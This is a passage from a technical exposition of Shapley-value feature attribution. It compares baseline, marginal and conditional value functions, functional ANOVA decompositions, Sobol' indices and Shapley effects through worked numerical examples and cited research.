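The baseline rule complies because its reference point b is the same for every x. Some explanations instead choose a different reference point for each x. For example, a rejected applicant may want to know how they differ from similar applicants who succeeded, so a natural reference point is the nearest neighbour with the opposite decision. Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, use a set of nearest neighbours for each input. They consider this tailoring necessary for a contrastive explanation.

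With a single neighbour b(x), the rule is v(x, S) = f(x_S, b(x)_R), where R is the set of absent features. This rule can fail to define a decomposition. In the two-feature model, let the class of a point be the sign of f, and suppose that the only training points with a positive output are (1, 0) and (−1, −3), where f equals 1 and 2 respectively. The inputs (1, −0.7) and (1, −3) both have negative outputs and share x1 = 1, but the neighbour of the first is (1, 0) and the neighbour of the second is (−1, −3).

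| Input | Neighbour | No feature | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Both | Dividend of {1} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.7) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | 0 |
| (1, −3) | (−1, −3) | 2 | −8 | 2 | −8 | −10 |

The dividend of {1} is 0 for one input and −10 for the other, although both have the same x1. This dividend is f(x1, b_2(x)) − f(b(x)), and both terms depend on x2 because x2 helps determine which training point is nearest. In general, every coordinate that affects the distance or the class can affect the value of every coalition except the full one. Even the empty coalition has a value of 1 for one input and 2 for the other.

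The Shapley formula works as usual at each input taken alone. It gives attributions of 0 and −2.1 at (1, −0.7), and of −10 and 0 at (1, −3), and each pair validly explains one comparison. But no decomposition of f can produce both pairs, because attributions from a decomposition always sum to f(x) minus a constant that is the same at every input. Here the amount subtracted is 1 at one input and 2 at the other.

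A compliant version would have to choose the reference for a coalition S from x_S alone. It could not require the reference to be a neighbour of the opposite class, because the class of x depends on all the coordinates. Information about absent features also leaks when an image method replaces absent pixels with blurred ones, because a blurred pixel is an average over its surroundings, which can include other absent pixels. Covert and colleagues report this for Meaningful Perturbations, a method that does not use Shapley values.

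### One function, many attributions

The equal-split formula takes a decomposition as given. Suppose f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 and we want to explain the prediction of 6 at (2, 3). The obvious decomposition has a single interaction term, x1·x2, and gives each feature 3. But the components f_1 = x1 and f_12 = x1·x2 − x1 also sum to f. At (2, 3) they equal 2 and 4, so feature 1 gets 2 + 4/2 = 4 and feature 2 gets 4/2 = 2.

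The second decomposition comes from an ordinary value function, the one that the baseline rule defines with the reference point (0, 1), because f(x1, 1) = x1 and f(0, x2) = 0. The decomposition with only an interaction term comes from the reference point (0, 0). Hu and Wang's warning applies here, since someone who wants attributions for the reference point (0, 1) but halves the product in the formula for f gets 3 and 3 instead of 4 and 2.

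Moving a function t(x1) from the interaction to the main effect of feature 1 raises feature 1's attribution by t(x1)/2 and lowers feature 2's by the same amount. Since t is arbitrary, feature 1's attribution at the point (2, 3) can be any number, and feature 2's is 6 minus that number.

An extreme choice of decomposition puts all of f into the component for the full set of features and makes every other component zero. Every feature then receives f(x)/d, even one that f ignores. For the two-feature model at (1, −0.7), each feature receives −0.55. This does not violate Shapley's axioms, because they apply to the game and not to f. The corresponding value function is zero for every coalition except the full set, so each feature changes the value from zero to f(x) when it enters last, and none is a null player unless f(x) is zero.

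Hu and Wang's condition on unused features rules out this last value function, but it does not determine a unique decomposition. The baseline rule satisfies the condition with any reference point, and the points (0, 0) and (0, 1) give different decompositions. A unique decomposition requires an identification constraint. Each baseline rule implies the constraint that a component must be zero whenever one of its variables equals its reference value. For example, the interaction for the reference point (0, 1) is x1·(x2 − 1), which is zero at x1 = 0 and at x2 = 1. The constraint of functional ANOVA needs no reference point, but in its classical form it assumes that the inputs are independent.

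## Independent inputs: the classical functional ANOVA

Functional ANOVA replaces the reference point of the baseline rule with a population. It requires every component except the constant to average to zero over each of its own variables. If the features are independent, exactly one decomposition meets this requirement.

Independence means that the values of some features carry no information about the others. The only other assumption is that f is square-integrable, meaning E[f(X)²] is finite, so the output has finite variance. Owen and Prieur point out that the features can be images or sounds, as long as the output is a number. Under these assumptions, the functional ANOVA is also called the Hoeffding–Sobol' decomposition, after Wassily Hoeffding and Ilya Sobol'. Sobol' used it in papers of 1990 and 1993 to measure the importance of inputs.

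### Building the components from averages

The construction starts with the average output and works up from small sets of features to large ones:

f_∅ = E[f(X)]

f_S(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)] − Σ over all T inside S, except S itself, of f_T(x_T)

As before, R contains the features outside S. The main effect f_1(x1) is the average output when feature 1 has the value x1, minus the overall average. The interaction f_12(x1, x2) is the average output for that pair of values, minus the overall average and both main effects. When S contains every feature, no features are left to average over, so the first term is f(x). All the components therefore sum to f(x).

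Take f(x1, x2) = x1·x2, and let the features have means μ1 and μ2. Independence gives E[X1·X2] = μ1·μ2, and the recursion produces

- f_∅ = μ1·μ2
- f_1(x1) = μ2·(x1 − μ1)
- f_2(x2) = μ1·(x2 − μ2)
- f_12(x1, x2) = (x1 − μ1)·(x2 − μ2)

If the features are always positive, μ2 is positive, so the main effect of feature 1 rises with x1, as one would expect. When both means equal 1, the prediction of 6 at (2, 3) is the sum of a baseline of 1, main effects of 1 for feature 1 and 2 for feature 2, and an interaction of 2.

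Every component here except the constant averages to zero over each of its variables. To see why, write g_S(x_S) for E[f(x_S, X_R)], which equals the sum of all the components inside S, and average g_S over one of its variables, X_j. Because the features are independent, averaging over R and then over X_j gives the same result as averaging over all of them jointly. The result is therefore g for the set S without j, which is the sum of the components inside S that do not involve x_j. Averaging over X_j leaves those components unchanged, so the components that do involve x_j must average to zero in total.

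If S contains only j, the only component that involves x_j is f_j, so f_j averages to zero. If S is a pair {i, j}, the components that involve x_j are f_j and f_ij. Since f_j averages to zero, f_ij must too. The same argument then applies to sets of three features, and so on.

### Uniqueness, orthogonality and variance

Suppose that someone proposes another decomposition of f, with components h_S that also average to zero over each of their own variables. Average both sides of f(x) = Σ h_S(x_S) over the features outside S. Every component that involves one of these features vanishes, which leaves

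E[f(x_S, X_R)] = Σ over all T inside S of h_T(x_T)

The left side does not depend on the choice of decomposition. At a fixed x, the equations for all S imply that the numbers h_T(x_T) are the dividends of the game with values E[f(x_S, X_R)]. A game has only one set of dividends, so h_T equals f_T.

Any two different components are also orthogonal, meaning their product averages to zero. If S and T are different sets, some feature j belongs to one but not the other, say to S but not T. If we average f_S·f_T over X_j first, f_T stays fixed and f_S averages to zero, so the whole product does too. Since all components except the constant have mean zero, orthogonality makes them uncorrelated.

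The variance of a sum of uncorrelated terms is the sum of their variances. With σ²_S for the variance of f_S(X_S) and σ² for the variance of f(X),

σ² = Σ over all non-empty S of σ²_S

This equation is the "analysis of variance" in the method's name. Because the components are orthogonal, the constant plus the main effects form the additive function with the smallest mean squared distance from f, and that distance equals the sum of the variances of the interactions.

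### SHAP values as shares of the components

When features are independent, the values of the kept features do not affect the distribution of the absent ones, so the marginal and conditional value functions are equal, as Fumagalli and colleagues state in a theorem. Their dividends are the ANOVA components at x, and splitting each component equally among its features gives the SHAP values.

We can also reach this result one component at a time. If we treat f_S as a model and apply the marginal rule to it, a coalition that lacks any feature in S has value zero, because f_S averages to zero over that feature. A coalition that contains all of S has value f_S(x_S). The resulting game is a multiple of Shapley's unanimity game for S, so each feature in S gets an equal share of f_S(x_S). Adding these shares across components gives the attributions for f. Components from other decompositions usually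 do not produce such a game, because they do not average to zero over an absent feature.

In the two-feature model f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, both features have mean 0 and variance 1. With independent features the constant is 0, since E[X1·X2] = 0. The average output for a given x1 is x1, and the average output for a given x2 is x2. The components are therefore x1, x2 and 2·x1·x2, the three terms of the formula. At (1, −0.7):

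| | Component | To feature 1 | To feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f_1 | 1 | 1 | |
| f_2 | −0.7 | | −0.7 |
| f_12 | −1.4 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Total | −1.1 | 0.3 | −1.4 |

The attributions are 0.3 and −1.4, the same as under the baseline rule with reference point (0, 0). They agree because, by a theorem of Fumagalli and colleagues, ANOVA and the baseline rule at the mean give the same components when the features are independent and f is multilinear (linear in each variable when the others are fixed). With a squared term, the two rules differ. One of the functions that Herren and colleagues use for comparison contains 0.125·x3², which they explain at x3 = 1. With a baseline of zero, feature 3 receives 0.125. With a standard normal X3, it receives 0, because the average of X3² is 1, the same as its value at x3 = 1.

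Independence does not determine which population to use, and this choice can change the attributions completely. Herren and colleagues also explain

f(x) = −2·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 0.5·x3 − 2·x2·x3

at the point (1, 1, 1). With independent standard normal features, the attributions are −2, 0.5 and −0.5. With independent normal features centred on the point itself, with a standard deviation of 0.25, all three are 0. The components are unique in both cases, but they describe deviations from two different averages. In a lender's model, the corresponding choice is whether to compare an applicant with all applicants or only with similar ones.

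### Dividends and ANOVA components when features depend on each other

Herren and colleagues define the component f_S(x_S) as the average of f(X) given X_S = x_S, minus the components for all proper subsets of S. For any feature distribution, this recursion produces the dividends of the conditional rule, and splitting each dividend equally among its features gives that rule's Shapley values. When features are dependent, however, the dividends generally do not average to zero over each of their variables, they can be correlated, and their variances need not sum to σ².

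Early versions of the paper did not distinguish the dividend decomposition, which always holds, from functional ANOVA, which assumes independence. A November 2022 version interprets SHAP as an equal division of functional ANOVA terms without stating a condition, although the worked example just before it uses independent features. The current version adds the words "assuming independent features" and explains in a footnote that earlier versions had not made the distinction. The acknowledgments say that the connection with Harsanyi's dividends surfaced through the first author's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

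The correction matters for a method the paper adapts from Giles Hooker. The method searches for a small set of components that accounts for most of a model's variation, so that computing the Shapley values requires fewer averages. The search adds up component variances, starting with the main effects, and stops when their sum reaches a chosen share of the total. This stopping rule makes sense only if the variances of all the components sum to σ². The current version therefore states that the averages for this search come from a distribution with independent features.

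The features must be independent under the distribution we average over, which can differ from the distribution of the data. If we shuffle each column of the lender's data separately, the features become independent, apart from sampling error. The ANOVA interpretation then holds, but the averages include unrealistic combinations of age and income, as they do under the marginal rule.

### Sobol' indices and Shapley effects

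The component variances describe how much each set of features contributes to differences between predictions across the population. Sobol' proposed two ways to summarise them for a single feature j. The first-order index counts only the main effect, σ²_j. The total index counts every component that involves the feature:

total index of j = Σ over all S that contain j of σ²_S

The first-order index is also the variance of E[f(X) | X_j], the best prediction of the output from feature j alone. The total index is the variance that remains, on average, when we know every feature except j. A feature is important if its first-order index is large and unimportant if its total index is near zero. Analysts usually divide both indices by σ² to get proportions.

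In the two-feature model, the components have variances of 1, 1 and 4, which sum to 6. Each feature has a first-order index of 1 and a total index of 5. Neither index divides the variance among the features, since the first-order indices leave out the interaction and sum to 2, while the total indices count it twice and sum to 10.

The Shapley value does. The theorem that Owen proved in *Sobol' indices and Shapley value* (2014) covers the game in which a set of features is worth the variance it explains. Feature j receives

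Σ over all S that contain j of σ²_S / |S|

In *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2016), Eunhye Song, Barry Nelson and Jeremy Staum named this share the Shapley effect. Each feature in the two-feature model has a Shapley effect of 1 + 4/2 = 3.

If the features are independent, a feature's Shapley effect lies between its first-order and total Sobol' indices. All three count the feature's main effect in full, but the variance of an interaction between it and other features, |S| features in all, has a weight of 0 in the first-order index, 1/|S| in the Shapley effect and 1 in the total index. Variances are never negative, so the three quantities come in that order. Owen notes that the same bounds hold for any totally monotone game, meaning one without negative dividends.

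He also presents the bounds as a practical tool, because the Sobol' indices are comparatively easy to compute. A standard method estimates both indices for all d features from N·(d + 2) model runs, with N often in the hundreds or thousands. The exact Shapley formula, by contrast, requires the explained variance of every subset of features. The bounds are tight when interactions are weak, because the two indices then nearly coincide. In the two-feature model, however, the bounds only place each feature's share of the variance between 1/6 and 5/6.

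The split also hides interactions, as Rabitti and Borgonovo observe in *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*. The additive function √3·x1 + √3·x2 has the same Shapley effects as the two-feature model, 3 and 3, although two thirds of that model's variance comes from an interaction. They propose a separate index for groups of features.

### The variance of an attribution

Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) link value functions for single predictions to value functions for the variance of the output. The link requires some care, because the variance of a feature's SHAP value across the population is not its Shapley effect. With independent features, the SHAP value φ_j(X) is a sum of uncorrelated terms f_S(X_S)/|S|. Its variance is therefore

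Var(φ_j(X)) = Σ over all S that contain j of σ²_S / |S|²

The divisor is squared because halving a quantity divides its variance by four. In the two-feature model, φ_1(X) = X1 + X1·X2 has variance 1 + 4/4 = 2.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol' index | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Variance of the SHAP value | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Shapley effect | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total Sobol' index | 5 | 5 | 10 |

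The variances of the two SHAP values sum to 4, but the SHAP values sum to f(X), which has a variance of 6. The difference of 2 is twice the covariance between the SHAP values. Each contains half of the interaction, so their covariance is a quarter of the interaction's variance, or 4/4 = 1.

The Shapley effect assigns one of these two covariance terms to each feature. More generally, a feature's Shapley effect is the covariance of its SHAP value with the prediction. The covariance of f_S(X_S)/|S| with f(X) is σ²_S/|S| because f_S is uncorrelated with every other component. Given the SHAP values for a sample of independent inputs, one can therefore estimate the Shapley effects from them without a second calculation over subsets.

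Shapley effects and the variances of SHAP values can rank features differently. In the model √2·x1 + √5·x2·x3, with independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, feature 1 has a Shapley effect of 2 and the other two have 2.5 each. Feature 1 therefore ranks last by Shapley effect, but it ranks first by the variance of its SHAP values, which is 2 compared with 1.25 for each of the others. The rankings differ because the variance of SHAP values gives less weight to interactions than Shapley effects do.

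### Variance shares with dependent inputs

Features in observational data are rarely independent, and when features are dependent, the variances of the components generally do not sum to σ². The variance explained by a set of features S is still well defined, because it is the variance of E[f(X) | X_S] for any distribution. Owen and Prieur therefore recommend applying the Shapley formula directly to this explained variance, without first constructing an ANOVA.

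Owen and Prieur show that the resulting effects exist for every square-integrable f and that they are never negative, because adding a feature to a set cannot reduce the variance that the set explains. An alternative approach, generalizing ANOVA itself to dependent inputs, restricts the possible distributions and can give a feature negative importance. Owen and Prieur regard both as conceptual problems. If importance can be negative, a feature that f ignores, with an importance of zero, can rank above one that f uses.

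The effects also do not change if we replace a feature with an invertible function of it, such as income with its logarithm. If two features determine each other, they receive equal shares. Owen and Prieur illustrate this with f = 10⁶·x1 + x2, where x1 always equals 10⁶·x2. The first feature has a far larger coefficient and variance, but f can be written as a function of either feature alone, so each gets half.

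Some combinations of values may also be impossible. Owen and Prieur consider the weight of a sea turtle as a function of two features, whether the turtle is male and whether it is bearing eggs. No turtle has both properties, so a method that fixes one feature and varies the other cannot work for an egg-bearing turtle. The explained variance of each feature is still well defined, and so are the Shapley effects.

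For a linear function of jointly normal features, f(x) = β_0 + Σ β_k·x_k, Owen and Prieur derive each marginal contribution explicitly. When feature j joins a set S, the explained variance rises by

Cov(X_j, Σ over k outside S of β_k·X_k | X_S)² / Var(X_j | X_S)

The sum in the covariance is the part of f that does not directly involve the features in S, and it includes feature j. The effect is the Shapley-weighted average of these contributions.

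Under this formula, a feature can have a positive Shapley effect even if its coefficient is zero. Suppose f(x1, x2) = x1, and the two features have variance 1 and correlation ρ. Feature 2 alone explains ρ² of the variance, because it helps to predict feature 1, but it adds nothing once feature 1 is known. Its Shapley effect is the average of these two contributions, ρ²/2, and feature 1's is 1 − ρ²/2. With ρ = 0.3, the effects are 0.045 and 0.955. This result is acceptable if the question is whether feature 2 carries information about the output, but not if the question is whether changing feature 2 while feature 1 stays fixed would change f.

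Since the effects are Shapley values, they are still equal splits of dividends. Fumagalli and colleagues show that with dependent features, covariances enter these dividends. Let f_S now be the components of the conditional rule. The variance explained by S is the variance of the sum of all components inside S, so it equals the sum of Cov(f_L, f_M) over all L and M inside S. If we group these terms by the union of L and M, the uniqueness of dividends gives

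m(S) = Var(f_S) + Σ over all L ≠ M with L ∪ M = S of Cov(f_L, f_M)

The sum contains each pair twice, once in each order. With independent features all these covariances are zero, which leaves Owen's result.

For f(x1, x2) = x1, the conditional rule gives main effects x1 and ρ·x2 and the interaction −ρ·x2. The interaction has variance ρ², but the covariances contribute −2ρ², so the dividend of the pair is −ρ². It is negative because the features carry overlapping information: x1 alone explains a variance of 1 and x2 alone explains ρ², but the two together explain only 1.

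Once dividends can be negative, the Sobol' indices, still defined in terms of explained and remaining variance, need not bracket the Shapley effect. Suppose that X1 and X2 are independent and each equals 1 or −1 with probability 1/2, and let X3 = X1·X2. The model returns x3. Feature 1 explains no variance alone and adds none when the other two features are known, so its first-order and total indices are both zero. But if only X2 is known, adding feature 1 raises the explained variance from 0 to 1. This happens in one of the six orders of entry, so its Shapley effect is 1/6. The three features are pairwise independent, so a correlation table would not reveal the dependence. Song and colleagues report that the first-order and total effects can fail to measure sensitivity for dependent inputs, even when used together, and this example is an extreme case.

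In the two-feature model with jointly normal features and a correlation of 0.3, the average output for a given x1 is 1.3·x1 + 0.6·x1², which has a variance of 2.41. Feature 2 explains the same amount, and the total variance is 6.96. The dividend of the pair is 6.96 − 2.41 − 2.41 = 2.14, compared with 4 when the features are independent. The interaction component of the conditional rule has a variance of about 3.28, but the covariances among the components subtract about 1.14. Each feature's Shapley effect is 2.41 + 2.14/2 = 3.48, half of the total, because the model is symmetric in the two features.

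## Dependent inputs: three ways to average features out

When features are correlated, the baseline, marginal and conditional rules generally give three different decompositions of the same model, and so three different sets of attributions.

We return to f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2 at the point (1, −0.7), where the inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.3. The baseline rule with the reference point (0, 0) doesn't use the input distribution, so its values are the same as before.

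Under the marginal rule, the empty coalition has the value E[f(X)]. The average of X1·X2 is the correlation, 0.3, so this value is 2·0.3 = 0.6. If only feature 1 is present, we average x1 + X2 + 2·x1·X2 over X2, which leaves x1 because X2 has mean 0. Likewise, the coalition with only feature 2 has the value x2.

Under the conditional rule, we again assume jointly normal inputs, so the average of X2 given x1 is 0.3·x1. Feature 1 alone then has the value

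x1 + 0.3·x1 + 2·x1·(0.3·x1) = 1.3·x1 + 0.6·x1²

which is 1.9 at x1 = 1. The same formula gives −0.91 + 0.294 = −0.616 for feature 2 alone. The components follow by subtraction, and half of the interaction goes to each feature:

| | Baseline at (0, 0) | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of feature 1 alone | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Value of feature 2 alone | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.616 |
| Constant f_∅ | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
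| Main effect f_1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Main effect f_2 | −0.7 | −1.3 | −1.216 |
| Interaction f_12 | −1.4 | −0.8 | −1.784 |
| Attribution φ_1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.408 |
| Attribution φ_2 | −1.4 | −1.7 | −2.108 |

In each column, the constant, the main effects and the interaction sum to the prediction, −1.1. The baseline attributions also sum to −1.1, because they are relative to f(0, 0) = 0. The other attributions sum to −1.7, because they are relative to the average prediction of 0.6.

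With independent features, the marginal and conditional decompositions are the same, and for a multilinear f they also equal the baseline decomposition at the means. These results follow from a theorem by Fumagalli and colleagues, which also covers linear models with dependent features. For those models, the marginal decomposition equals the baseline decomposition at the means, because the average of a linear function is its value at the average input. Our model is multilinear but not linear, so even a correlation of 0.3 makes all three decompositions differ.

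The marginal rule is also the average of the baseline rule over reference points drawn from the population. With the reference point (b1, b2), the interaction is 2·(x1 − b1)·(x2 − b2). Averaging this over correlated reference points gives 2·x1·x2 + 2·0.3, which is −0.8 at (1, −0.7).

### The constraint behind the marginal rule

The marginal components do not satisfy the constraint of classical functional ANOVA, because they need not average to zero. For a correlation ρ, they are

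- f_∅ = 2ρ
- f_1(x1) = x1 − 2ρ
- f_2(x2) = x2 − 2ρ
- f_12(x1, x2) = 2·x1·x2 + 2ρ

With ρ = 0.3, each main effect averages to −0.6 and the interaction averages to 1.2.

Hiabu and colleagues found the constraint that these components do satisfy, which they call the marginal identification. For every set S of features, it requires

Σ over all T that share a feature with S of ∫ f_T(x_T)·p_S(x_S) dx_S = 0

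where p_S is the joint density of the features in S. In words, if we average over the features in S, the components that involve any of them must cancel in total, though not one by one. Take S = {1} in the example. Averaging over X1 turns f_1 into −0.6 and f_12 into 0.6, whatever the value of x2, and the two cancel.

Their theorem states that every f has exactly one decomposition of this kind, with the components

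f_S(x_S) = Σ over all V inside S of (−1)^(|S| − |V|) · E[f(x_V, X_R)]

where R contains the features outside V. These are the dividends of the marginal rule. To see why, average f over the features in R. The components inside V do not change, and under the constraint all the others cancel, so

E[f(x_V, X_R)] = Σ over all T inside V of f_T(x_T)

As in classical functional ANOVA, the equations for all V together uniquely determine the components, which are the dividends of the value function. Conversely, the dividends satisfy these equations by definition, so the rest of the average of f must be zero, which is the constraint.

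The left side of the equation is the partial dependence function of V, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. Its graph for one or two features is a partial dependence plot. For a single feature, the plot shows the constant plus the main effect, f_∅ + f_1(x1), which in the example is the straight line x1. The marginal decomposition is the only one whose components add up to the partial dependence functions in this way, again because dividends are unique.

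### Deleting a feature from a model

The constraint also makes it easy to remove features after training, because averaging f over the features in S is equivalent to deleting every component that involves one of them. Hiabu and colleagues use this to remove the effect of a protected attribute such as sex, assuming that sex can influence the other features but not the reverse.

In one simulation, men work 40 hours a week on average and women 30. Salary is one unit per weekly hour, plus 20 units for being male. A fair model should keep the difference due to hours, about 10 units, and drop the other 20. The full model predicted a median difference of 29.79 between men and women. Retraining the model without sex also gave 29.79, because hours predict sex almost perfectly in these data. Deleting the components that involve sex reduced the difference to 10.57. On a real data set of incomes, the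 difference fell from 0.13 to 0.07 with retraining and to 0.05 with deletion, although the causal structure of those data is unknown.

The same deletion in the conditional decomposition would leave E[f(X) | hours], the full model's average output among people with those hours. A model trained on hours alone to minimise squared error estimates the same quantity, so the conditional version would have kept nearly the whole difference in the simulation.

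### An attribution of zero

For any correlation ρ, the marginal attribution of feature 1 in the two-feature model is

φ_1(x) = x1 − 2ρ + (2·x1·x2 + 2ρ)/2 = x1 + x1·x2 − ρ

At (1, −0.7) with ρ = 0.3, the main effect contributes 0.4 and half of the interaction contributes −0.4, so the Shapley value is zero. Hiabu and colleagues attribute this to the interplay of correlations and interactions.

The interaction alone, however, can make φ_1 zero where the model still depends on x1. With independent features, φ_1 = x1·(1 + x2), which is zero for every x1 when x2 = −1. But f(x1, −1) = −x1 − 1, so the output falls by one for each unit increase in x1. Correlation moves the zeros of φ_1 to the curve x1·(1 + x2) = 0.3, which passes through (1, −0.7).

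The marginal attributions are also exactly 0.3 lower than the baseline attributions for both features, because the average prediction has risen from 0 to 0.6 and the equal split subtracts half of the increase from each feature's attribution. Feature 1's attribution of zero means that it makes no net contribution to the difference from the average prediction, but the model may still use it.

### An interaction in an additive model

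The conditional rule can produce an interaction even if f has none. Bordt and von Luxburg give the example f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2, with jointly normal features that have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Knowing x1 changes the expected value of X2 to ρ·x1, so the value of feature 1 alone is (1 + ρ)·x1. The constant is zero, so this value is also the main effect. The interaction has to make up the difference between the main effects and f:

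f_12(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − (1 + ρ)·x1 − (1 + ρ)·x2 = −ρ·(x1 + x2)

The two main effects count the information that the features share twice, and the interaction subtracts it again. Each feature bears half of this correction, so the attributions are

φ_1(x) = (1 + ρ/2)·x1 − (ρ/2)·x2

φ_2(x) = (1 + ρ/2)·x2 − (ρ/2)·x1

At (1, −0.7) with ρ = 0.3, the conditional rule gives 1.255 and −0.955. The marginal rule gives 1 and −0.7, the two terms of the formula, whatever the correlation. It recovers the components of an additive model even when the features are dependent. Bordt and von Luxburg see this as a purely statistical reason to prefer the marginal rule, since the argument needs no causal assumptions.

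The model with the product term contains both kinds of interaction. Its conditional components are

- f_1(x1) = (1 + ρ)·x1 + 2ρ·x1² − 2ρ
- f_12(x1, x2) = 2·x1·x2 + 2ρ − ρ·(x1 + x2) − 2ρ·(x1² + x2²)

and f_2 has the same form as f_1. The main effect is curved, although f is a straight line in x1 for any fixed x2, because the expected X2 moves along with x1. A plot of E[f(X) | X1 = x1], which Fumagalli and colleagues call an M plot, would show this curve where the partial dependence plot shows a line.

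Unlike the marginal components, the conditional components all have mean zero across the population, except for the constant. E[f(X) | X_S] has the same average, E[f(X)], for every S, so these averages cancel in the alternating sum. The ANOVA constraint is stricter than having mean zero, and the components can still be correlated. In the additive model, for example, the correction −ρ·(x1 + x2) is negatively correlated with both main effects when ρ is positive. Hierarchical orthogonality, which requires each component to be uncorrelated with lower-order effects, gives another decomposition.

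### The case for marginal averages

All these decompositions add up exactly to f, so we can't use that to choose between them. The debate is about what it means to drop a feature.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, trace the disagreement to a confusion between observing and intervening, a distinction from Judea Pearl's work on causality. Learning that an applicant is 22 changes our guess about their income, but typing 22 into the age field of an application leaves the income field unchanged. Janzing and colleagues argue that dropping features should be modeled as an intervention, so the dropped features should keep their unconditional distribution. They therefore reject the SHAP software's theoretical justification, which refers to conditional expectations. They consider the unconditional averages that the software uses as an approximation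 correct, and the attempts to improve on them flawed.

The strongest objection to the conditional rule is that it can give a nonzero attribution to a feature that has no effect on the model's output. For f(x1, x2) = x1 with jointly normal features, the conditional components found earlier give feature 2 an attribution of ρ·x2/2, while the marginal rule gives it zero. At (1, −0.7) with ρ = 0.3, the conditional attribution is −0.105.

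The amount can be much larger. Fumagalli and colleagues ran an experiment with four jointly normal features of mean 0 and variance 1, where the target was

2·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3

plus a little noise. They explained a correctly specified model at (1, 1, 1, 1). With a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of features, the conditional main effect of x4 was about as high as those of the features in the formula. For the exact function, these main effects are 6.37 for x4 and 6.5 for each of the others. The interactions then remove most of the overlap, and the Shapley value of x4 is about 1.68, compared with an average of about 1.81 for the other three. The ignored feature thus receives nearly a quarter of the total of 7.1.

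*Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to models that predict the time until an event such as death. These models often model the hazard, the momentary risk of the event for someone who has not yet had it. If a feature has no direct effect on the hazard, its marginal component for the log-hazard is zero. But its conditional component can be nonzero, and can even vary over time, if the feature depends on another whose effect does.

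Defenders of the conditional rule can reply that x4 carries information about the model's output, because someone who knows only x4 can predict it almost as well as someone who knows only x1. If attributions are meant to show which features are informative, an attribution of zero for x4 would be wrong.

### The case for conditional averages

The marginal rule evaluates f at combinations of features that rarely or never occur, where the model had little or no training data. In the jointly normal example, every combination is possible, but with a correlation of 0.9 a point such as (2, −2) is extremely unlikely, and the marginal averages still include it.

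Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland made this objection with risk management in mind. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, their objection is that the marginal rule gives implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features. For example, if f(x1, x2) = 10·x1 − 9·x2 and the features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.99, the prediction at (1, 1) is 1. The marginal attributions are 10 and −9, while the conditional attributions are 0.595 and 0.405.

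Whether 10 and −9 are implausible depends on what they are used for. If the two features always move together, these numbers describe large effects that nobody will see separately. But if a data-entry error raises x1 by one and leaves x2 unchanged, the output rises by 10, and the conditional attributions do not show this.

A second objection is that models with identical predictions on all realistic inputs can receive different marginal attributions. Suppose that two features are each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 and are always equal. The models x1, x2 and x1·x2 then return the same output for every input that occurs. The following table explains their prediction of 1 at (1, 1):

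| Model and rule | No feature | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Both | φ_1 | φ_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x2, marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x1·x2, marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Any of the three, conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The marginal attributions differ because the models differ at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where there are no data. Hiabu and colleagues point out that this makes manipulation possible, and cite 2020 experiments in which Slack and colleagues hid the importance of protected features. If feature 1 in the table is protected, replacing the model x1 with x2 lowers that feature's attribution from 0.5 to 0 without changing any real applicant's prediction.

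Janzing and colleagues could answer this as well. The three models are different functions, and the second does not use feature 1, so different attributions are correct if the question is about the function. An auditor who wants to know whether applicants with different values of the protected feature get different predictions is asking a different question, which can't be answered from the function's formula alone.

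### Why no rule satisfies both sides

No rule can avoid both objections by using f only where there are data and giving zero to every feature that f does not use. The models x1 and x2 in the table agree wherever there are data, so such a rule must give them the same attributions. The first model does not use feature 2 and the second does not use feature 1, so both attributions must be zero for both models. But they also have to sum to 0.5, the difference between the prediction and its average.

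Hiabu and colleagues also conclude, in general terms, that an explanation that uses only the region with data must depend on the correlations between features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a compromise, "manifold-aware" Shapley values, which use the marginal quantity but fill in absent features only with values that keep the input realistic. In the table, the only realistic way to complete x1 = 1 is x2 = 1, so this method gives the same values as the conditional rule and also credits a feature the model ignores.

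*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), whose authors include SHAP's creators Lundberg and Lee, uses two applications with real data to argue that the choice between marginal and conditional attributions should depend on the application. It describes marginal attributions as "true to the model" and conditional ones as "true to the data". Langbein and colleagues adopt the same distinction in 2026. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends marginal values for debugging and conditional ones for measuring predictive importance.

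These labels describe the main difference but are not exact. In the two-feature model, the marginal attribution of feature 1 falls from 0.3 to 0 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.3, although the model stays the same. Only the baseline rule depends on just the model and a reference point. Fumagalli and colleagues therefore order the rules by how much the feature distribution influences them, from the baseline rule (least) to the conditional rule (most). "True to the data" also refers only to the features. If the model predicts defaults badly, conditional attributions still explain its predictions rather than the defaults themselves.

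Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi widened the choice further in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2020). According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, they listed at least four versions: two use conditional expectations, a third uses a fixed baseline, and a fourth uses a random baseline. The random baseline corresponds to the marginal rule.

### Interventions in the world

The term "interventional" is ambiguous. Janzing and colleagues intervene on the model's inputs, and changing one input, like one field of a form, never changes another. An intervention in the world can have further effects. For example, if an applicant gets a better-paid job, their debts may fall as well.

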